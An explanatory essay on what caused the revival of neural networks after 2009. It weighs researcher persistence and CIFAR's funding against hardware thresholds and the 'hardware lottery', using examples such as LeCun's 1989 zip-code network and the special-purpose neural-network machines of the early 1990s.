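# Hardware or patience: what explains the revival of neural networks after 2009

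## What has to be explained, and the two explanations

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote for it. Today's best-known artificial intelligence systems, including chatbots, run on neural networks. Few researchers expected this. In the late 1990s and for most of the 2000s, most researchers in machine learning, the field that studies programs that learn, preferred other methods, and a small minority kept working on neural networks. Between about 2009 and 2014, the majority came to favor neural networks too.

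People explain that revival in two ways. One explanation is that a few stubborn researchers, helped by patient funders, kept an unpopular idea alive until it worked. The other is that computers got fast enough. Which one is right matters to anyone who funds research, including research on AI safety. If it is the first, funders have reason to support researchers through years of little success, but if it is the second, that support may not have changed much.

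### What changed

In 2009 neural networks won three contests in reading connected handwriting, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). The best record of what followed is the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph and failed if none was right. According to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winners of 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, the leading rival method, and failed on 28.2 and 25.8 per cent of the test photographs. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, cut this to 16.4 per cent. By 2014 almost every team used neural networks, and the winner failed on 6.7 per cent. A trained human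 fails on about 5 per cent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

The 2012 result is a convenient date for the revival. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, use it in a passage quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), where they say that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken the winning kind of network until that contest. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) puts the switch earlier, between 2009 and 2012, partly because researchers were already training large models on graphics chips by then. Both are probably right, for different people. The choice of date affects the explanation, because anyone who pins the revival on one contest in 2012 will look for its cause among the things that were new that year.

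### How the methods and the machines work

An artificial neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A network has layers of neurons, each feeding the next. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness of each pixel, and its outputs are ten probabilities, one per digit. Training starts from random weights. The computer shows the network an image of a two, checks the probability it gave for "two", and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It then repeats this with millions more images.

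In a network with several layers, it is hard to know which weights to adjust, because changing a weight in a middle layer affects later layers in complicated ways. Backpropagation solves this by calculating how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It starts with the last layer and works back to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate each layer's results from those of the layer after it. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised the procedure in 1986, though others had found the basic idea earlier.

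A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small filters at every position. A filter five pixels wide and five high has 25 weights for a black-and-white picture, however large the picture is. Filters in the first layer come to respond to edges, and those in later layers respond to patterns of edges, such as circles and eventually faces.

All this takes a great deal of arithmetic. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part, and researchers count these operations to measure how much computing a job takes. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so each image requires a million multiplications and about as many additions. Running 1.2 million images through that layer once takes about 2.4 trillion operations, not counting backpropagation,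 and training normally goes through the images many times.

An ordinary processor does its calculations more or less in sequence. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has hundreds of small units that calculate at the same time, because a video game has to draw many parts of the screen at once. GPUs suit the million multiplications in the layer above well, since none of them depends on the result of another. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) puts the gain in training speed at 50 times or more, and credits the games market with driving down the price of GPUs.

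The rivals were kernel methods. A kernel is a formula that scores how alike two examples are. To label a new photograph *x*, the program compares it with stored training photographs *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, and adds up their weighted votes:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here K is the kernel, and training finds the vote weights *a* and the constant *b*. The support vector machine, the best-known method of the family, gives most training examples no vote and relies on those near the border between categories. Its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, which nobody could guarantee for a neural network. But somebody has to choose the formula for likeness in advance, whereas a network learns what to look for. Comparing every pair of training examples also takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large, since 1.2 million photographs make about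 700 billion pairs. A simpler, linear version avoids these comparisons, and the 2011 ImageNet winner used it on hand-designed image features.

### The patience explanation

On this view, the revival needed researchers who persisted while the idea was unpopular, and funders who supported them. Understanding AI describes Hinton as having spent decades promoting neural networks "despite near-universal skepticism", and expresses hope for more "stubborn nonconformists" when the present approach stops yielding progress. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* calls these researchers "a few holdouts like Hinton". The funder in these accounts is usually Canadian. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered Hinton funds for a research programme, after what History of Data Science's *Geoffrey Hinton* describes as more than two decades of obscurity.

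The patience explanation assumes that nobody else would have taken up the idea in time, though people who make the argument tend to skip this step. The papers of the 1980s and 1990s were still in libraries, so if persistence mattered, a field must lose something when people leave it that can't be recovered from papers. This might be the practical skill of getting a network to train at all, or the supply of students who think it worth trying.

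Hinton has played down the heroic version. In The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), he calls the idea of a few people keeping a torch burning "a nice myth". He says that many psychologists also believed in the approach but couldn't make it work because they lacked computing power and data. His remark deserves some weight, since he has more to gain than anyone from the heroic version. But he grants that the idea was true within artificial intelligence, and that matters most here, because it is not obvious that psychologists who liked neural networks as a theory of the mind would have gone on to build a winning image classifier.

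### The hardware explanation, in two forms

According to the hardware explanation, computing power, data and suitable machines decided when neural networks succeeded, and persistence did not. Patrick Winston of MIT said in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that there were no impressive results "until computers grew up". People who agree with him can mean two rather different things.

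The threshold claim is that neural networks were the better method all along but could show it only once computing was cheap enough. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the standard version, in which data from the web and cheap computation moved the "sweet spot" from kernel methods to deep networks, and researchers rediscovered ideas that had lain dormant. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) adds that neural networks kept improving as the training data grew, and that a thousandfold rise in GPU power over ten years made large ones trainable. If accuracy is plotted against scale, kernel methods lead at first but level off, while neural networks keep improving. The threshold is the point where the two curves cross. Understanding AI notes that LeCun's 1998 document reader had 60,000 adjustable weights and that AlexNet,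 which had much the same design, had 60 million. "Better all along" must therefore mean better at a scale that nobody could yet afford, which implies that researchers working below the threshold were right to choose kernel methods.

The lottery claim, named after Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), is that neural networks won because they suited the hardware and software that happened to be available, not because they were better than the alternatives. GPUs are good at multiplying large tables of numbers because games need that, and neural networks happen to consist mostly of such multiplications. If most buyers had wanted chips with other strengths, some other method might now be dominant.

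The two claims imply different strategies for a funder. If the threshold claim is true, neural networks were going to win and only the date was uncertain, so it makes sense to watch the price of computing and be ready. If the lottery claim is true, the winner was uncertain too, and funding different chips or software might have changed the outcome.

### Necessary, sufficient, binding

A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark. Each is necessary, because there is no fire without it. No one of them is sufficient to guarantee a fire, but the three together are. When people say what caused a fire, they name the ingredient that was missing until the end. In a dry barn they name the spark, because the hay and the air were already there. If sparks have been flying all day over fuel in an airless chamber and somebody lets air in, they name the air.

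Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discussed a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient, since the fire also required flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. It wasn't necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together sufficed, and other sets would have sufficed too. Hinton's group, a pair of GPUs and the ImageNet photographs were one such set in 2012. The dispute over the persistent researchers is about whether another set, with a different group in it, was nearly ready.

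Something can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives philosophers' stock example, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first shoots him dead, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The first assassin plainly caused the death, but without her the dictator would have died anyway. The distinction matters to a funder, who pays to change the outcome. Being necessary for an outcome doesn't by itself make a cause important. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* observes, a murdered president's death also required his grandmother to give birth to his mother.

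The binding input is the ingredient (ideas, people, computing, data or software) whose shortage holds up progress at a given time. The word "binding" comes from development economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* advises governments to work first on the constraint whose removal would bring the biggest gain. The delay is how many years later the revival would have come if one ingredient had been missing.

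A crude formula shows how the binding input works. Suppose that the revival comes as soon as the last ingredient is good enough:

T = max(t_ideas, t_people, t_computing, t_data, t_software)

Each *t* is the year in which that ingredient was ready, and the binding input is the one with the largest *t*. Suppose the ideas were ready in year 0, the data in year 20, computing in year 22, and the other ingredients between years 0 and 20. Better ideas five years sooner would not have changed the date of the revival, and faster computers five years sooner would have brought it forward by only two years, because the data would not have been ready until year 20.

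That calculation estimates the effect of having more of an ingredient sooner. The delay from having less of it is a different quantity, and it can be large even when the benefit of having more is small. A fire is almost never short of oxygen, but removing the oxygen still puts it out. Computing may have been scarce throughout the 1990s, with enough believers in neural networks to use what there was, and losing all of those believers could still have delayed the revival by years. The length of the delay depends on how fast newcomers would have caught up. If an independent group was about to get there anyway, the delay would have been close to zero. Overcoming Bias' *The Function of Prizes* applies the same reasoning to simultaneous discoveries, where each discoverer's marginal contribution is near zero.

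The formula also treats the ingredients as independent, but they weren't entirely independent, because people can bring forward the date when the computing becomes available. In 2009, by his own account, Hinton told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy graphics cards from Nvidia, the leading maker.

### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can rerun the 2000s without Hinton or without video games, and Hooker admits that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But the two explanations predict different things in the historical record.

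- If hardware was binding, groups with no connection to the persistent researchers should have succeeded with neural networks within a few years of GPUs becoming cheap and easy to program. Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its chips to general calculation, in 2006.
- If people were binding, the successes should trace back to a few laboratories and their students, while GPUs elsewhere did other work.
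- On the threshold claim, rival methods that got the same machines, the same data and comparable effort should still have lost.
- On the lottery claim, rival methods should have done about as well as neural networks if they had run on chips and software that suited them as well as GPUs suit neural networks.

Neural networks can be compared with some rivals on the same machines, because some rivals did run on GPUs. A team from the University of Amsterdam trained a kernel method on a GPU and won the 2011 ImageNet contest for locating objects in photographs. The test is lopsided, however, because a rival that matched neural networks on GPUs would badly damage the threshold claim, but losing to them would not refute the lottery claim, which is that GPUs favour neural networks.

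Researchers' academic lineage can also mislead. Even if hardware decided everything, the first successes would probably have come from the few laboratories that had working neural-network code when the chips arrived, so a lineage leading back to Toronto fits both explanations. A more useful measure is the time between those laboratories' first successes and the first by a group that had not drawn on their work. A gap of a year or two would mean that persistence brought the revival forward very little.

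## 1986 to 2003: neural networks that worked, on computers that limited them

Three years after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, it had a practical use. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing, each a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels. The network misread 102 of the test digits, about 5 per cent, a result the team believed was as good as any other system's at the time.

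The network had 9,760 weights but 64,660 connections, because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at many positions. The team also tried an ordinary network with about as many weights but no shared filters, which misread 8.1 per cent. Sharing weights therefore removed more than a third of the errors but required six times as much arithmetic per image. A network with fewer weights generally needs fewer examples, so the design reduced the amount of data needed by using more computation.

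Training took three days on a SUN-4/260, a desktop computer for engineers. In that time the network went through the training set 23 times and so saw 167,693 images. One image requires about 64,000 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) on the way forward. Suppose that the backward pass costs twice as much, since the computer needs one round of multiplications to trace the error back through the layers and another to work out the weight changes. Then:

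64,000 × 3 × 167,693 ≈ 32 billion multiply-adds

32 billion ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 124,000 multiply-adds per second

The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the team also measured the network's errors on all 9,298 images after each pass, which could have increased the work by as much as 40 per cent.

The team had faster hardware than this. To run the finished network, it used an off-the-shelf board with a digital signal processor, a chip for handling sound and similar signals. At its peak the board could do 12.5 million multiply-adds per second, about a hundred times the training rate. But it had only 256 kilobytes of memory, and the training images would have filled seven times that even at one byte per pixel. The training software also ran on the workstation. *SN* (Bottou and Le Cun, 1988) had introduced this simulator the year before. Bell Labs researchers later used SN to develop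 a cheque reader that, by some estimates, processed 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques written in the United States. Banks were relying on a neural network while the method was out of favour, and AT&T had commercial reasons to pay for the work, whether or not the company was patient.

Hooker dates the improvement in neural network software to the 2000s, but her first example, Lush, is a later name for SN. Bell Labs had SN more than ten years before most other researchers had anything comparable.

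### What better ideas and more data would have added

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI development at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 network to find out how much of the later progress had come from ideas and how much from data. The original digits appear to be lost, so he drew replacements at random from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

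He then brought in techniques that had become standard since 1989, keeping the network the same size.

- The original network aimed at an output of +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, and training reduced the squared difference. Karpathy made it output probabilities and penalised low probabilities for the right digit.
- He replaced the training procedure with AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's adjustments automatically and also keeps the weights small.
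- He shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel, so that the network saw slightly different versions of each digit. This required 60 passes through the data instead of 23.
- He added dropout, which switches off a random quarter of the signals into the largest layer during training, so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. He also gave the neurons a simpler function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training now took 80 passes.

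Separately, he kept the 1989 methods but trained on 50,000 images, about seven times as many. Finally, he combined the larger dataset with the modern techniques.

| Version of the network | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| With probabilities as outputs | 7,291 | 87 |
| And AdamW | 7,291 | 72 |
| And shifted images | 7,291 | 43 |
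| And dropout with simpler neurons | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern techniques, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

The ideas removed 50 of the 82 errors, while the extra data alone removed 28. But the ideas also nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have turned three days on the SUN into almost twelve.

The extra data would have required far more computing than that. Karpathy mentions the expense of labelling more digits and notes that the finished network would have run just as fast. But to train it, he went through the 50,000 images 100 times, or 5 million presentations, about 30 times as many as in 1989. On the SUN, that run would have taken three months. So even if the post office had given Bell Labs 50,000 labelled digits in 1989, the team could hardly have used them in this way.

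The exact numbers are only a rough guide, partly because the MNIST digits differ from the Buffalo digits. Karpathy also chose his changes while watching the errors on the same 2,007 images that he used for the final score, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Luck could easily explain the gap between 32 and 24 errors, but not the gap between 82 and 32.

A bigger problem is that Karpathy knew in hindsight which techniques to try. The runs on the smaller dataset in the table would have taken about four weeks on the SUN, and a researcher in 1989 would also have had to run all the experiments that failed. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that researchers could not have found good techniques without quick trials. If he is right, some of the experiment's apparent gain from ideas is due to computing.

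After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that further gains would have to come from a bigger network, so in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. He also noted that some important later inventions matter mostly in large networks. One is the residual connection, which lets a signal skip layers. A researcher who thought of it in 1989 and tested it on zip codes would probably have seen no benefit and dropped it.

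Karpathy also found that training was slower on an A100, a powerful modern GPU, than on the laptop's ordinary processor. The network was tiny and learned from one image at a time, so most of the GPU was unused. He expected that processing the whole training set at once on a GPU would make training about 100 times faster than on the laptop. A GPU in 1989 would therefore have helped only if researchers had also changed how the network learned or made it much larger.

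### Three weeks for one experiment

Slow training affected what people built. LeCun and colleagues mention a speech-recognition network by Alexander Waibel that had only about 18,000 connections but took 18 days to train on a small supercomputer. Waibel therefore built large networks from smaller ones that he could train separately.

By 1993 Bell Labs had a database of 60,000 digits, and training one network on all of them could take three weeks. One computer can do 17 such experiments in a year. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, therefore looked for a way to predict from short runs which long runs were worthwhile. They started from the fact that a network makes more errors on new examples than on its training examples, and that the two error rates approach each other as the training set grows. In its simplest form, their model is:

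test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

Here *l* is the number of training examples, *a* is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data, and *b* and *α* describe how far from that rate the network starts and how quickly it approaches it. The two errors add up to 2*a*, whatever the size of the training set. Their difference is 2*b*/*l*^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A researcher can train on a few small samples, draw the two lines and extend them to the full database.

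They tried this on a real decision, whether to replace the laboratory's existing network with one that had extra filters. The existing network came from *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, in which Le Cun, Boser and colleagues had modified the 1989 zip-code network to use about a quarter as many weights but 50% more connections. Training on 12,000 digits already showed that the new network would do better, but not by how much. The lines predicted that at 60,000 digits its error rate would be less than half the old network's. The team then spent the three weeks training it on 60,000 digits, and the prediction was about right.

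Training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best was an unreliable shortcut. Cortes and colleagues warn against it with a graph of three classifiers, in which the best one at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice beyond 15,000. As an invented example, suppose that classifier A's error rate is 3 per cent plus 20,000/*l*, and classifier B's is 1 per cent plus 50,000/*l*, where *l* is the number of training examples. At 10,000 examples, A makes 5 per cent errors and B makes 6. They are equal at 15,000. At 60,000, A makes 3.3 per cent errors and B makes 1.8, an advantage that nobody could have seen by comparing their scores at 10,000.

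This is a small-scale version of the threshold claim, with data in place of computing. Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, who are better known for their work on support vector machines, were among those who published it in 1993. Researchers at the time knew that rankings could change with scale, but they lacked the means to find out at what scale this would happen.

### Machines built for neural networks

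Ordinary processors are poorly suited to neural networks, mostly because of memory. A processor fetches its numbers through a single channel, a limitation engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. When one image passes through a fully connected layer with a million weights, the processor has to fetch every weight and uses each one only once. It can easily spend more time waiting for data than multiplying.

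Hooker gives this as a main reason for the long gap between the invention of backpropagation and its success, and writes that training networks with multiple layers on such processors "simply wasn't possible". That is true only of large networks. An ordinary workstation trained the 1989 network, which had three layers between its input and its output, in three days.

The remedy is to use many processors at once, each with its own memory, and engineers were already building such machines. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) ran backpropagation on the GF11, an experimental IBM computer, and trained 900 million connections per second with only 356 of its 566 processors working, compared with about 41,000 per second on the SUN. Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company, made the Connection Machine, whose second version, the CM-2, had up to 65,536 very simple processors. *Network learning on the connection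 machine* (1987) describes the first program for training neural networks on it. The program could handle 16 million connections, about 250 times as many as the zip-code network had, at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer.

Hooker argues that most of the special machines engineers built, including the Connection Machine and the Ring Array Processor, favoured logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. She names the languages PROLOG and LISP, and says these machines suited neural networks poorly. If that were right, it would be good evidence for the lottery claim, since neural networks would have lost because engineers had built the wrong machines.

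Measured speeds suggest that the CM-2 model of the Connection Machine, at least, was not poorly suited to backpropagation. *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, compares how many connections per second various computers could process. It gives 180 million for the CM-2, 50 million for a Cray X-MP supercomputer, 250,000 for a SUN 3 workstation and 35,000 for the Symbolics 3600, a computer built to run LISP. The paper calls the CM-2 a general-purpose machine, and users could program it in C or FORTRAN as well as LISP. Zhang and colleagues worked for the manufacturer and calculated the CM-2's figure from a run on a sixteenth of the full machine, so it may be too high. Hooker also has the 1985 model in mind, whose designers may have been thinking mainly of other kinds of AI.

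Hooker is wrong about the Ring Array Processor, which was built for neural networks. Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues, who helped to build it at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, write in *Software for ANN training on a Ring Array Processor* that they did so "with ANN algorithms in mind", where ANN stands for artificial neural network. The paper Hooker cites for the machine, *The Ring Array Processor (RAP)* by Morgan, Beck and colleagues (1992), describes it in the subtitle as a peripheral "for connectionist applications". Connectionist was then a common word for neural networks.

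The two machines divided the work differently. The Connection Machine got its speed by holding many copies of the same network, up to 1,024 for a network of ordinary size, and giving each copy a different example. It then added up the weight changes. But this meant the weights changed less often, and LeCun and colleagues had found that a network learns much faster when its weights change after every example. The Ring Array Processor instead divided each layer's weights among its processors, which passed their results around a ring. It could therefore adjust the weights after every example and still keep all the processors working.

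The Berkeley machine was built from cards that each held four signal-processing chips. A ten-card version had a peak speed of about a billion operations per second, compared with 2 million for a good workstation, the SPARCstation 2. With 40 processors, the team measured 106 million connection updates per second in training. At that rate, the arithmetic for the 1989 network would have taken less than two minutes, although the network was too small to keep 40 processors busy. Kohn and colleagues say they had completed training studies that would have taken a workstation more than a century.

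In the early 1990s, one laboratory had a machine designed for neural networks that gave it hundreds of times the computing power of its peers. It used the machine for speech recognition, and no revival followed. This is only weak evidence that more than computing power was missing, because training AlexNet would have taken even this machine more than a decade.

Hooker argues that such machines died out for economic reasons. Ordinary processors improved so predictably that a special machine could soon lose its lead, and few customers wanted one in the meantime. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its initial money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran out. A 1991 analog neural network chip, which calculated with continuously varying electrical signals instead of digits, was promising but, in her account, short-lived, because each new design required custom silicon and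 cost too much.

The lack of customers probably mattered more than the loss of the lead. A single chip in the Ring Array Processor had a peak speed 16 times that of a whole SPARCstation 2. If speeds double every two years, workstations would need about eight years to catch up, which is a useful lifetime for a research machine. But no games industry was buying these machines by the million, so their makers could not spread the cost of the next design over many buyers. For the lottery claim, this means that hardware had to be cheap as well as suitable, and demand from other buyers eventually made it cheap.

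### Why kernel methods won

The support vector machine came out of the same laboratory as the zip-code reader. Papernotes' *LeNet*, a summary of the research around LeCun's 1998 network, traces it to a 1992 paper by Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik. Boser had worked on the zip-code network with LeCun, and Bell Labs researchers wrote some early support vector machines in SN. These researchers had seen a neural network work before they turned to kernel methods.

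LeCun's 1998 network and a support vector machine were about equally accurate. According to Papernotes, the network misread 0.95 per cent of the digits in its test and the support vector machine misread 1.1 per cent. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so the network made 95 errors and the support vector machine made 110, a difference that could be due to chance.

The support vector machine had also received less help. It used a polynomial kernel, which multiplies two images *x* and *y* pixel by pixel, adds up the products and raises the result to a power *d*:

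K(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + 1)^d

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change the sum, so the method makes no use of which pixels are neighbours, whereas LeCun had built that knowledge into the network's filters. Somebody who wanted to classify medical records, which have nothing equivalent to neighbouring pixels, could reasonably expect the network's small advantage to disappear.

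Kernel methods were also easier to use on the slow computers of the 1990s, although GPUs would later give neural networks the advantage. The designer of a network had to choose the number of layers and filters, the size of the weight adjustments, the random starting weights and when to stop training, and could discover that a choice was bad only by training the network. When a run took three weeks, few people could test many choices. A support vector machine required only a kernel and a penalty for mistakes, and it trained reliably. Comparing pairs of examples was manageable at this scale, since 60,000 digits make 1.8 billion pairs, while the ImageNet photographs make about 400 times as many.

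Someone who chose kernel methods in 2000 therefore read the evidence correctly, but that evidence came from small datasets and an easy task. When both methods get 99 digits out of 100 right, and some of the rest are hard even for a person to read, a better method can improve the score only slightly. The learning-curve technique of 1993 could have helped, but Cortes and colleagues had used it to extrapolate from 12,000 digits to 60,000, a factor of five. The ImageNet training set was 20 times larger again and consisted of photographs, which are much harder to classify than digits. Comparing the two methods at that scale required a million labelled photographs and a computer that could process them, and in 2003 no machine-learning group had both.

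## 2004 to 2009: the CIFAR programme and the researchers who kept going

In 2004 CIFAR, a non-profit that brings scattered researchers together to work on a common question, started the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme and put Hinton in charge. The programme was small and its members had other funding, which people who credit it with the revival seldom mention.

### What the programme cost

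Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists three grants from CIFAR: $10,000 in 2003 to write a proposal, $2.5 million in 2004 for a five-year programme and another $2.5 million in 2009 to renew it. The programme therefore received half a million dollars a year, presumably Canadian, since he marks several of his American grants as being in US dollars. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) gives the same annual figure.

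Other published figures are higher. One is about $10 million over ten years, and another is $10 million a year. The second can't be right. According to Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013), $25 million of federal money made up about a third of CIFAR's revenue over the five years to 2011–12, so the whole institute took in about $15 million a year and had many other programmes to pay for. The annual figure is probably a ten-year total reported by mistake as a yearly one.

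The figure of $10 million over ten years is harder to dismiss, because it may include a share of CIFAR's staff and running costs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), which had replaced Industry Canada, counted 14 CIFAR programmes. An equal split of $15 million a year would have given each about $1.1 million. So the best estimate is $5 million in grants over ten years, and perhaps twice that with overheads.

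### What the money bought

CIFAR's members stay at their universities, and the institute has no laboratory of its own. It pays for them to meet, typically two or three times a year, and gives them some research money. Outside experts review each programme every five years.

Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, names ten early members besides Hinton, including LeCun, Bengio, Andrew Ng of Stanford and Max Welling, who later worked in Amsterdam. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* adds two neuroscientists, Terry Sejnowski and Bruno Olshausen. If CIFAR had divided its half million equally among these thirteen people and spent nothing on meetings, each would have received about $38,000 a year, which might have supported a student but not a research group.

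CIFAR mostly paid for researchers to meet one another. Hinton lists twelve CIFAR workshops and five summer schools between 2004 and 2009. Many of the workshops were about vision or the brain, with titles such as "The Perception of Human Motion" and "Inhibitory Interneurons". The goals stated in the proposal were to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways, not to beat support vector machines at sorting photographs. The group held its first workshop with GPUs in the title in May 2011, two years after Hinton had told other researchers to buy them.

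The summer schools may have mattered more than the workshops. The first, a week in Toronto in 2005, had 28 participants, chosen by competition. Five of Hinton's students completed doctorates between 2004 and 2009, so the school reached several times as many young researchers in a week as his group produced in six years. Students could also learn things there that were hard to learn from papers. Choosing the settings for one kind of network, for example, took experience that newcomers didn't have, so in 2010 Hinton wrote a practical guide to training it.

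CIFAR probably gave Hinton little extra time away from teaching in these years. In the 2000s he also held a Canada Research Chair, a government-funded professorship worth $200,000 a year, and such chairs usually come with a lighter teaching load. CIFAR had helped him make time for research earlier. He told the institute that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship, which let him pursue his research alongside his teaching.

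CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, is named after the institute. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Hinton took the photographs from a much larger collection that other researchers had gathered from the web, and they paid students to check the labels. Hinton lists no separate grant for this work, but given the name, CIFAR very likely paid for it.

Labelling CIFAR-10 can't have cost much. If students looked at five photographs for every one they kept, and spent five seconds on each, the work took about 420 hours, or around $8,000 at $20 an hour. CIFAR-10 was useful for trying out ideas quickly, but the ImageNet training set was 20 times larger and its photographs were far more detailed. If CIFAR did pay for the labelling, it funded data only in a small way.

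### Who else was paying

Hinton's own list of grants contradicts the occasional claim that CIFAR was almost the only organisation willing to support neural networks in these years.

| Funder | Grant to Hinton | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gatsby Foundation, a British charity | £10 million, 1998–2008 | A research unit in London, which he directed until 2001 |
| Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada | $121,000 a year from 2002, $122,000 from 2007 | General research |
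| Canada Research Chair | $200,000 a year for seven years from 2002 | Professorship in machine learning |
| Canada Foundation for Innovation and an Ontario fund | $487,714, 2002–2006 | Computers and software |
| CIFAR | $500,000 a year from 2004 | The whole programme, shared among its members |

Before CIFAR started its programme, Hinton had over $400,000 a year from Canadian public funds. That excludes the Gatsby money, most of which presumably stayed in London when he left. His colleagues may have thought that neural networks were a dead end, but they respected him and wanted to hear what he had to say. He became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1998, gave invited lectures at 14 other institutions in 2002, and received the research excellence award of the main international conference on artificial intelligence in 2005.

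This weakens the claim about CIFAR more than the patience explanation as a whole, because Canada's research council was also a patient funder and kept paying Hinton while neural networks were out of favour. We also can't infer much about Hinton's students from his grants. Somebody finishing a doctorate in 2004 didn't have his reputation, and may have had trouble publishing or finding a job. A programme that introduced young researchers to sympathetic professors at other universities could have helped them a great deal at little cost.

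### What the members say

The participants believe the programme worked. According to *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality*, members said Hinton's leadership had created an open atmosphere and directly sped up their work. Olshausen said of Hinton's presence, "If Geoff is listening, I've got to listen too." Welling said even students in the Netherlands had heard of the new methods and were taking them up.

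These witnesses have a stake in the story, and so does the institute. Sandusky, writing for CIFAR, says that opinion about neural networks changed with the institute's support. *Creating computers that work like the human brain*, from the partner organisation Brain Canada, says that CIFAR "took a risk" on researchers who wanted to revive the field. The story has been valuable to CIFAR. In 2017 the Canadian government announced $125 million for the institute to support a national AI strategy, 25 times what Hinton's programme had received in grants over ten years.

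The members' claim is also more modest than the popular version. They told the magazine writer that the rise of deep learning, the current name for work with many-layered networks, was inevitable and that the programme had only made it come sooner. This is easier to believe because they had every reason to say that they had saved the field, and did not. However, they did not say how much sooner, and a gain of six months would mean something very different to a funder from a gain of ten years.

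The Canadian government also had trouble measuring the institute's effect. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warned that results are difficult to credit to CIFAR because other funders pay for most of its members' work. The best-known result of the programme's early years is a good example of this difficulty.

### The deep belief network

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, which described a way to train a network with several hidden layers (those between the input and output). Researchers had long found such networks difficult to train with backpropagation, except for convolutional networks.

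The difficulty arises partly because the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of the neuron's function. The S-shaped function that most people then used has a slope of at most 1/4. Along a path through five such neurons, joined by weights no larger than 1, the signal falls to at most 1/4⁵, or about a thousandth, of its original size, so the early layers barely learn.

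Hinton and his colleagues avoided the problem by training one layer at a time. Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units that hold the pixels of an image and a layer of hidden units that come to represent features such as strokes. Each visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer don't connect to each other, which is why the machine is called restricted. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0).

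The machine doesn't sort images into categories. Training it means making images like those in the training set probable. Every combination of visible units *v* and hidden units *h* has a number called its energy:

E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

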